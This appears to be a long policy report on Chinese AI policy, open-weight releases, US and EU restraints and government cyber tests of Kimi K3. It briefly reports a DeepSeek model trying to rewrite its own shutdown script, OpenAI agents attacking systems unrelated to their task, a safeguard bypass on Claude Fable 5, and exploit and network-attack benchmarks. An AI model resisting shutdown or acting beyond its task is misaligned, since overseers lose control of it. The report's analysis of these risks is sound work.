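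Demand may matter more for smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX, which, unlike Huawei, can't count on having customers. It also matters for software, because engineers find many faults only when they try to train a large model. DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025 was expensive, but Huawei's engineers saw what went wrong, and a year later Z.ai had trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing could have gained much of that experience by paying a few laboratories to test Huawei's chips while letting all laboratories buy as many H200s as Washington would license.

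## Kimi K3 and the debate over releasing model weights

Beijing limits its AI researchers' travel, but so far it has let companies release the weights of their best models for free. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 27, a day ahead of schedule, it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. Within a day of its launch, it replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

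The day after the launch, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has embraced open models without yet deciding how far to limit them. Some observers concluded that the speech settled that question, but the phrase Xi used goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. In the same speech he also called for security and control, and he ended by warning about loss of control over AI.

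### Why Beijing has allowed it

A developer can't recall published weights, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see who modifies them. Cheung and Wang explain Beijing's tolerance of such releases by its broad idea of security, which includes not depending on foreigners. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights, but it doesn't explain why Beijing allows their release to the whole world, since Moonshot could give those institutions copies privately.

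Foreign influence explains that better. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing promises to help poorer countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Washington can block chips from reaching China, but in the summer of 2026 it had no legal way to stop the spread of weights that a company had already published.

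Officials may also see little danger in releasing the weights. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough compute to threaten China with such a model, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. The hardware is expensive, since at one byte per parameter Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But an attacker could rent access to open models from data centres around the world, and those outside China don't have to follow Chinese rules on monitoring users.

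### What the developers gain

Moonshot and its rivals have their own reasons to publish their models' weights. Outside programmers adapt an open model, find its faults and make it run faster, which partly makes up for a shortage of compute. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of this work probably does little to improve the next Qwen, because adapting a model to one language or profession doesn't make the original better at mathematics. Open release also gives the developer less information about how its model is used. A company that runs its own chatbot can see what users ask and where the model fails, but it gets no such data from customers who run downloaded copies.

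Openness matters more for reputation and sales. Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek-R1 made its little-known developer famous. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the market. A foreign customer that runs a downloaded model keeps its data on its own computers. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026) gives the example of Harvey, an American legal software company that built its model Tenet on Kimi K3.

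Developers can still earn money from a model after releasing its weights. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, asked outside companies that host their models for a share of the revenue. Developers can also charge for their own hosted versions, and being well known helps them raise money and recruit.

Releasing Kimi K3's weights also helps Chinese chipmakers make the model run well on their chips. Engineers adapt a model to a new chip by rewriting the low-level code that carries out its calculations and then checking the results. They can do this for Kimi K3 because they can see every layer, but not for a closed model such as Claude. Huawei is important enough to get weights privately from any Chinese laboratory, so public release probably helps smaller chipmakers more.

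Not every company finds these reasons convincing. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service, then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Webster thinks Alibaba kept the earlier model closed for commercial reasons, because it has a large cloud business and more computers to serve customers than the start-ups do. If he is right, companies would close some Chinese models even without intervention from Beijing.

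### The meetings and the three tiers

While Moonshot was preparing its launch, officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. This is according to a news-agency report, based on three unnamed people, that The Straits Times carried in early July. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings over the previous month. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies attended, as did officials from the economic planning agency.

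One of the sources said officials had also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who can fund AI start-ups. Two said the government was still discussing the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models. The report could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about three weeks later, so the meetings had not produced a general ban by then.

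Legal scholars had already suggested possible compromises. In May, at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities before publishing it. "Strategic and frontier" technology would have to pass a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would release it only to a tightly controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of banned releases, covering any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

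The top tier, often described as "domestic use only", would be very hard to enforce for a model that the public can download, because anyone in China could copy the file and send it abroad. The government would have to require that the model be offered only as a hosted service or limit the weights to approved institutions, and either choice would also deny the weights to most Chinese developers.

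| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Filing and safety assessment for public AI services in mainland China | Law since August 2023 |
| Three tiers of control for open models | A scholar's proposal from May 2026 |
| A list of models too dangerous to publish | A scholar's proposal from 2026 |
| Limits on foreign access to the best models | Reported discussions in June and July 2026 |
| Security-law penalties for leaking AI technology | An idea officials reportedly raised at the same meetings |
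| DeepSeek's three risk levels | A company policy from December 2026 |

Cheung and Wang describe Beijing as "converging" on tiered control. They cite support from several prominent scholars and the fact that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the logic to ordinary readers in late July. Chinese state media don't usually promote ideas the leadership opposes, but the scholars' proposed tiers had not become law by August. Companies set the limits that appeared in the following months.

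### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster considers four developments that could lead to a clampdown. The most commonly mentioned is that dissidents might use open models to organise against the Communist Party, which he thinks is unlikely. To reach many people in China, a dissident still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. The best models need costly hardware, and their developers have trained them to avoid politics. Webster argues that if discontent became too widespread for surveillance to contain, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

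He takes cyberattacks more seriously. Criminals or foreign governments could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese computers, or to cause a disaster abroad that the world would blame on China. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly suggests in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that Beijing may find open models too dangerous to release as they approach Mythos's level of risk.

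Webster questions how much a new open model would add to the threat China faces. China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, who have better models anyway. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos also depended on skilled people and a lot of compute. The added threat would come from attackers who have the skill, money and motive to harm China and lack only a better open model, and Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist. Ransomware gangs seem a plausible example, since they already have skills and a motive and would benefit from cheaper labour.

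His third possible trigger is a demonstration that a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon. Even that might not end open release, because developers could remove dangerous information from the training data or teach the model to refuse. Removing the information is more useful for open weights, since anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals with further training.

The last possibility is a serious accident, such as a model escaping human control. Chinese experts told Webster that an accident like this would probably happen in America first, because American models are more advanced. Beijing could then stop a planned release, or require a specific fix and let the release go ahead. But the smaller China's lag, the less warning it would get. Officials would have time to write a rule before a Chinese model reached the same level if the lag were seven months, but they might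 only have time to call the companies if it were two.

Moonshot partly tested the cyber trigger in November, when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was probably about as capable overall as Mythos Preview. Beijing evidently didn't consider that level of general ability enough reason for a ban. But Moonshot had limited the model's hacking ability, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of a South China Morning Post article. It is not known whether officials asked for this.

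### Could the existing approval system control weights?

Beijing may not need a new law to control releases. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that it could extend the filing procedure for public chatbots, in which officials examine a company's training data and safety controls before launch. Officials could require evidence about hacking and autonomous action, order a new review after retraining, and restrict who may use the model. Hogue-Spears thinks this would require new technical standards but no new legal theory. He expects officials to prefer starting with tests at trusted institutions, then moving to hosted services that log their users, and later releasing a weaker version to consumers.

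The practical half of this argument is convincing. Officials already test models with the moderation filters switched off, so they have some experience examining something close to the raw model. A company that hopes to sell chatbots in China also has good reason to cooperate when the CAC asks it to wait.

The legal half is weaker because, as Hogue-Spears himself says, the Interim Measures regulate public services in China, not models. A laboratory that uploads weights to an American website for foreign programmers arguably provides no such service, and it could publish them before filing anything in China. Beijing would have to amend the Measures or use another power, such as export control, to close this gap. That may be why the commerce ministry led the meetings instead of the CAC. Officials could also ask a laboratory not to publish, and Webster has no doubt that the government can stop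 a release by legal or other means.

### Limits the companies set themselves

In the autumn of 2026 several companies began to restrict their own models. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent released Hy4 on November 4 after limiting its cybersecurity training data to defensive material. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the company left out instructions for building hacking tools and breaking into systems, and planned to publish the weights later with a safety report. Hy4 still learned to find flaws in software so that it could help repair them. Attackers need that skill too, so limiting the training data can't completely separate defensive from offensive abilities.

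DeepSeek went further on December 3 and published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The policy treats a hosted service and downloadable weights as separate releases that each need approval. Downloaded weights don't include the hosted service's filters, so DeepSeek tests any model whose weights it plans to publish with the filters off. Concordia AI, a safety organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

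DeepSeek covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of control. In each, it compares the new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
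| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | "Red-line" analysis, protective measures, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

The red lines are levels of danger that a model must not reach. DeepSeek based them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

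The levels are relative to the best open model. DeepSeek's recent models have trailed Moonshot's, and a model that also trails in all four risk areas needs only an ordinary assessment, however capable it is. Stricter conditions apply once DeepSeek is level with the best open model. A careless release by another company would raise that threshold and make DeepSeek's next release easier to approve. Moonshot's reported restraint with Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the threshold lower, because DeepSeek reaches L2 sooner when the best open model is weaker at hacking. To limit the total risk from open models, DeepSeek would need at least one fixed threshold. The red lines could provide one at L2 and L3, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of set numbers and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis.

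DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams that include product, operations, safety and law. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 程 (2026) adds in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will attach a statement to each model describing the risks it assessed and its reasons for the release, which will give outsiders something to check.

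On December 4, however, the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports the removal and relies on copies of the document that readers had saved, but gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text, or someone may have objected to it, so it is unclear whether the published version is still the company's policy.

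Four days later, another company, MiniMax, said it had restricted some abilities in the public version of its new model, M4, and would offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. This is close to the scholars' top tier. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents the decision as a sign of corporate responsibility. Regulators can inspect MiniMax at any time, so the company may also be anticipating what they will want.

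### What limits on release would do to Chinese AI

None of these limits would stop a laboratory from training a stronger model and using it for its own research, but they could make China look further behind than it is. If Chinese companies kept every new model inside China for three months, foreign testers would measure a lag three months longer, even though the models would be just as good. American companies make China look closer than it is when they hold back a model like Mythos.

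Any real loss would come through money and compute, and it would depend on the kind of limit. Take again the company that uses 70 units of compute for customers and 30 for research. If it stops publishing weights but still sells a hosted service abroad, some users whom foreign data centres now serve will move to its own computers. Should they need 10 more units, research would have 20 left. By the formula used above for chip shortages, losing a third of research compute for good would add

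ln(1.5) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.16 years,

or about two months, to the lag. The company would also earn more from each customer, but a shortage of chips would make that money harder to spend.

A domestic-only rule would instead cut off the company's foreign customers, freeing the chips that served them but ending the income. This would hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba, which has other businesses to fund its research. In both cases, the company would lose outside programmers' improvements but learn more from the customers it served directly.

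Closing the weights would partly offset these losses by giving less away to American laboratories. That gain is small while Chinese models trail, because American laboratories have better models and can learn more from Chinese research papers than from the weights. Other Chinese laboratories would lose more than American ones. They would duplicate even more of each other's work, and Liang Wenfeng reportedly already considered this duplication a problem. Secrecy would become more valuable to Beijing if a Chinese model took the lead, because American companies would then have a better model to copy.

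China's influence abroad would suffer more than its research. Foreign developers could keep using the weights they already had, but these would gradually become outdated. A foreign company that chose Chinese models for their openness could switch to Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, which was then only 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

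## Restrictions on AI in the United States and Europe

China's lag depends on how fast American companies advance as well as on what slows Chinese ones. American companies also slowed down in 2026, partly under orders and partly by choice. A government order took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days in June. OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

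### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to the German broadcaster DW, anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, demanding that it suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic said the order left it no choice but to shut both models down for all users.

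Lutnick's letter said the administration feared that intelligence services in countries like China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 26, OpenAI said it would temporarily offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers, at the administration's request. The administration lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 30. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

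Anthropic had warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Releases didn't halt, and Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, by early September.

The order can't have changed China's measured lag much. Analysts date a capability from a model's first release, which came before the letter, and Anthropic could also keep training other models. Anthropic's research may have slowed a little because its foreign staff could no longer use its best tools.

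Chinese companies got some publicity out of the affair. Shares in Z.ai rose by over 30% on the next trading day, but the company also released GLM-5.2 that day, so it is unclear which event investors were reacting to. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, adds that Chinese companies made the four most-used models that week on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many models. However, most of the week had passed before the letter with the order arrived. The longer-term risk for American companies is that foreign governments will hesitate to depend on a model that Washington can withdraw overnight.

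### The voluntary pauses

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has since removed live internet access from frontier training.

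In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for a more deliberate slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

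Many people who build these models wanted a way to slow down but doubted that any company would do it alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

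On November 30 Anthropic did act alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

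Outsiders have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

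### Why six weeks may cost only a few days

The AI Futures Project expects the delay to have very little effect. In its model of AI progress, the delay shifts the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not pause its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still test new methods, improve their data and train existing models further with reinforcement learning. The January run will use whatever they learn, so it should produce a somewhat better model than a November run would have. If dangerous capabilities are several models away, when they arrive also depends more on the total research done by then than on the date of any one run. Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks, so in the group's model about 94%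 of progress continues through the delay.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These limits would have a similar weakness because, as Pachocki concedes, they don't account for advances outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

Competition reduces the effect further. If the leading company loses *d* days and its closest American rival is *g* days behind, the American frontier is delayed by at most

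min(d, g).

If a US company pauses for 42 days and a US rival is 20 days behind it, the country's lead shrinks by only 20 days. For the same reason, a proposal for a joint pause summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai says that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause.

The estimate of two to three days depends on a forecasting model, and the AI Futures Project wants a far longer pause, so it has some reason to play down a short one. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The estimate also includes only the delay from the postponed run, and moving 100 people away from capabilities work could easily cause a longer one.

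Anthropic's other commitment may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Unlike a review before a public launch, a waiting period keeps researchers from using the finished model, so it also delays the next one, and the delays add up. Using the AI Futures Project's model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are not longer, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

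### Where the law stands

No federal law in the United States requires a licence to train an AI model or approval to release one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the order describes companies' participation as voluntary.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

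| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None has passed, and most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

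States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants any federal bill mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

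The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, but has postponed much of it. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so delaying them makes little difference to frontier research.

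The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally assess and reduce the model's most serious risks before selling it in Europe. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceeds that threshold, at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the rules can apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. The rules add costs and may keep some products out of Europe, but they don't limit how capable a model can be.

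### How these restraints differ from China's

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Chatbot rules exempt it, but officials restrict some travel and chip purchases | No general legal limit | The AI Act largely exempts it |
| Training | Data rules for companies that serve the public | No federal limit, though companies have paused by choice | Risk duties for developers of the largest models |
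| Release | Officials test public chatbots first | No approval required, but the June order removed two models | No advance approval for general-purpose models |
| Speech | Bans on political content | The Constitution protects most political speech | Narrow bans, for example on apps that make fake nude images |
| Who decides | Ministries and the CAC | Companies, the Commerce Department and legislatures | Elected legislators and member governments make the law, and the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
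| Who can check the decision | Courts under Communist Party leadership | Courts and Congress, though less easily on national security | EU courts |

The clearest difference from China is over speech. No American or European regulator makes a company train its model to avoid criticising the government, so Western developers avoid whatever burden that training imposes. The difference over research is smaller than one might expect. China's Interim Measures let a laboratory use its own unreleased model freely, while the June order barred some of Anthropic's researchers from using theirs.

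That order looks rather like Beijing's order against the sale of Manus. In both cases officials cited national security, held no public hearing and gave outsiders little to examine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the US government never published its directive. Paul Triolo told Gordon it was the first time any government had made a developer restrict a model by nationality.

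The two orders differ in what a company could do next. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final, so Meta could not appeal. Anthropic publicly called its order a misunderstanding and could have sued, but a lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control law from most ordinary court review. The administration lifted the restrictions before a court or Congress forced it to, so the June order barely tested American checks, which are formally stronger than China's.

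### Would caution hand China the lead?

People who oppose a slowdown argue that American rules bind only American companies. If the American lead is a few months and Chinese laboratories keep working, they say, a pause would lose time that the United States might not regain. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made this case against Amodei's first essay. Anthropic had supplied part of the argument earlier in 2026, when its paper on the year 2028 described America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei still says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

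Whether the argument works depends on how much delay a restraint causes. The table compares the delays from several restraints with leads of three and eight months, the low and high ends of the range in most broad tests.

| Restraint | Time lost | Share of a three-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | 18 days | 20% | 7% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 5% |
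| Anthropic's delay, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3% | About 1% |
| Anthropic's delay, counted in full | 42 days | 46% | 17% |
| A 60-day waiting period, by Gould and Bostock's estimate | 126 days | 138% | 52% |

These shares overstate the delay caused by the restraints of 2026, because the June order stopped sales but not training, and each pause affected only one company. Even if every American laboratory had lost all 18, 11 and 42 days, plus the 14 days of OpenAI's August pause, the total would be 85 days, just under three months. The restraints were therefore too small to give China the lead.

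If the proposed 60-day waiting period applied only to American companies, it would eliminate a three-month lead before superintelligence arrived and halve an eight-month lead. This assumes that the lead would otherwise stay the same, which is doubtful if AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than either lead. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown and concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

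A slowdown might cost less of the lead than it appears to, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. If a fraction *f* of an American delay of *d* months also delays China, the lead shrinks by

d × (1 − f).

If *f*, the share of an American delay that also delays Chinese laboratories, is one half, a two-month American delay would shorten the lead by one month. The essay *America First* describes it as very plausible that slower American progress would also slow open models elsewhere. However, nobody has a reliable figure for *f*, and it probably falls as Chinese laboratories develop more of their own methods.

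A company can also limit its losses by making a pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a laboratory stop work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. The laboratory would lose at most the time it spent waiting for others to respond.

### Other sources of room

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's main advantage over China is compute, which measuring the American lead in months leaves out. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if China caught up with the best American model, American companies could run far more copies of theirs and try more experiments, and this advantage would grow as AI did more of the research.

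Parrack also considers risks to this advantage, including China pooling its chips when the United States can't. If four American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. By the formula used above for chip shortages, the expected lag would fall from about 11 months to four. China's compute is still spread over many companies, so this is a future risk. The argument is also weaker for dangers that one model can cause, since an attacker with a sufficiently skilled model doesn't need nine times as many copies of it.

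China's own restrictions are a less dependable source of extra time for democracies. The measured lag already includes any delay that censorship, travel curbs and chip policy have caused Chinese laboratories, so adding that delay to the lag would count the same months twice. Beijing's rules give democracies extra time only if they keep slowing China, and no one has shown that they do. For example, losing a fifth of its compute would add a month to China's lag, which would cover most of one six-week pause but not a pause every year.

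A slowdown that China agreed to would be worth more than one it imposed on itself by accident. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown. The two governments have taken only a small step towards that, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced around Xi Jinping's state visit in September. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any agreement that keeps China permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten measures that would hold Chinese AI back. The United States would then have to decide how much of its lead to give up for a slowdown on both sides.

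## Cyber and safety tests of Chinese models behind the frontier

Keeping a lead over China would not stop people from misusing Chinese models. The harm a model can do depends on whether it has crossed an absolute threshold, such as being able to break into a poorly defended company's network by itself, not on its rank among other models. If American companies always stayed five months ahead, every dangerous ability they developed could still reach the public through Chinese models five months later.

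The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. On that estimate, if an American model crosses a dangerous threshold in January, the public will be able to download a model with the same ability between May and August. Until then, organisations with access to the American model can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

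They can't use all of that time. Roughly,

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to find, fix and install repairs.

If defenders wait one month for access and then need three months for repairs, a four-month Chinese lag leaves them no spare time and a seven-month lag leaves three spare months. Each month that Beijing's restrictions add to the lag gives defenders another month. But as long as Chinese models keep improving and Beijing lets companies publish the weights, which it does partly to gain influence abroad, the restrictions only postpone the danger.

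Something like this example happened in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (security flaws) in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as another model that can build complete attacks on its own. The defenders therefore had a lead of a little less than five months.

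Finding a flaw is also much quicker than getting a fix onto everyone's computer, and a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks during that gap. It did so for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

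UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task.

One task was writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. More powerful exploits score higher, and the most powerful kind gives an attacker control of the target. The other task was to attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

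| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes round the two Chinese ExploitBench scores to 32% and 24% in their text. The decimals and the American average come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

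Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed it in six and seven. One in ten sounds harmless, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

and 22 attempts would raise it to 90%. In a real company, however, failed attempts might alert the security staff. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for triggering alerts, and contained a deliberate path for the attack. Ten attempts also say little about the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

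The 44-point gap on ExploitBench overstates the American lead in tools available to hackers. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes switched off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, anyone with enough hardware could use its full ability. The size of the gap also depends on which American models are compared. In its report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5, both already on public release, and 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was fairly close to the first two. This comparison is accurate only to within a few points, since CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% in that report and 24% in the joint one.

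The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving them in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires research on real software. Irregular thinks the model lacks reliability over a long operation more than it lacks knowledge of security.

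The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for the weak scores. A White House adviser has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. If so, Kimi K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those answers. This would fit its good results on general tests and poor results on exploits. But the scores don't show that Moonshot copied anything, since a laboratory that had not trained its model to hack would get the same pattern.

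### How quickly the July results aged

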